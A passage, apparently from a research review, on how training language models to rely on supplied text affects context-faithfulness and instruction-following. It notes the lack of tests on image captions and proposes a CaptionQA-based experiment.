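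A shortage of training examples that require the model to use context may also contribute. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few requests in any of three instruction-tuning datasets depended on supplied text. Its remedy is to add a special marker to these context-dependent requests during training. Models then paid more attention to the supplied text when the marker appeared in a prompt.

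Making a model rely more on the supplied text has drawbacks, as it did with ParamMute. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful but cut its scores for following instructions by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop, because scores also fell considerably among answers of similar length.

### No tests on image descriptions

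Huang, Sun, Shi, Hagström, Kuleshova and their colleagues worked with text such as encyclopedia passages, news articles and short factual statements, and none reports a test on image descriptions. *Two Views, Two Strengths* cites work that applies contrastive decoding to vision-language models, but those models receive the picture itself.

The existing results are a weak basis for predictions about captions because they mostly concern knowledge conflicts, whereas captions more often omit the detail in question. A useful test would give a muted reader and an unmuted one the short captions from CaptionQA, with the option to decline, and count how often each picked an answer that the caption didn't contain. It would also need questions like the one about the wet pavement, to check that the muted reader could still draw ordinary inferences.
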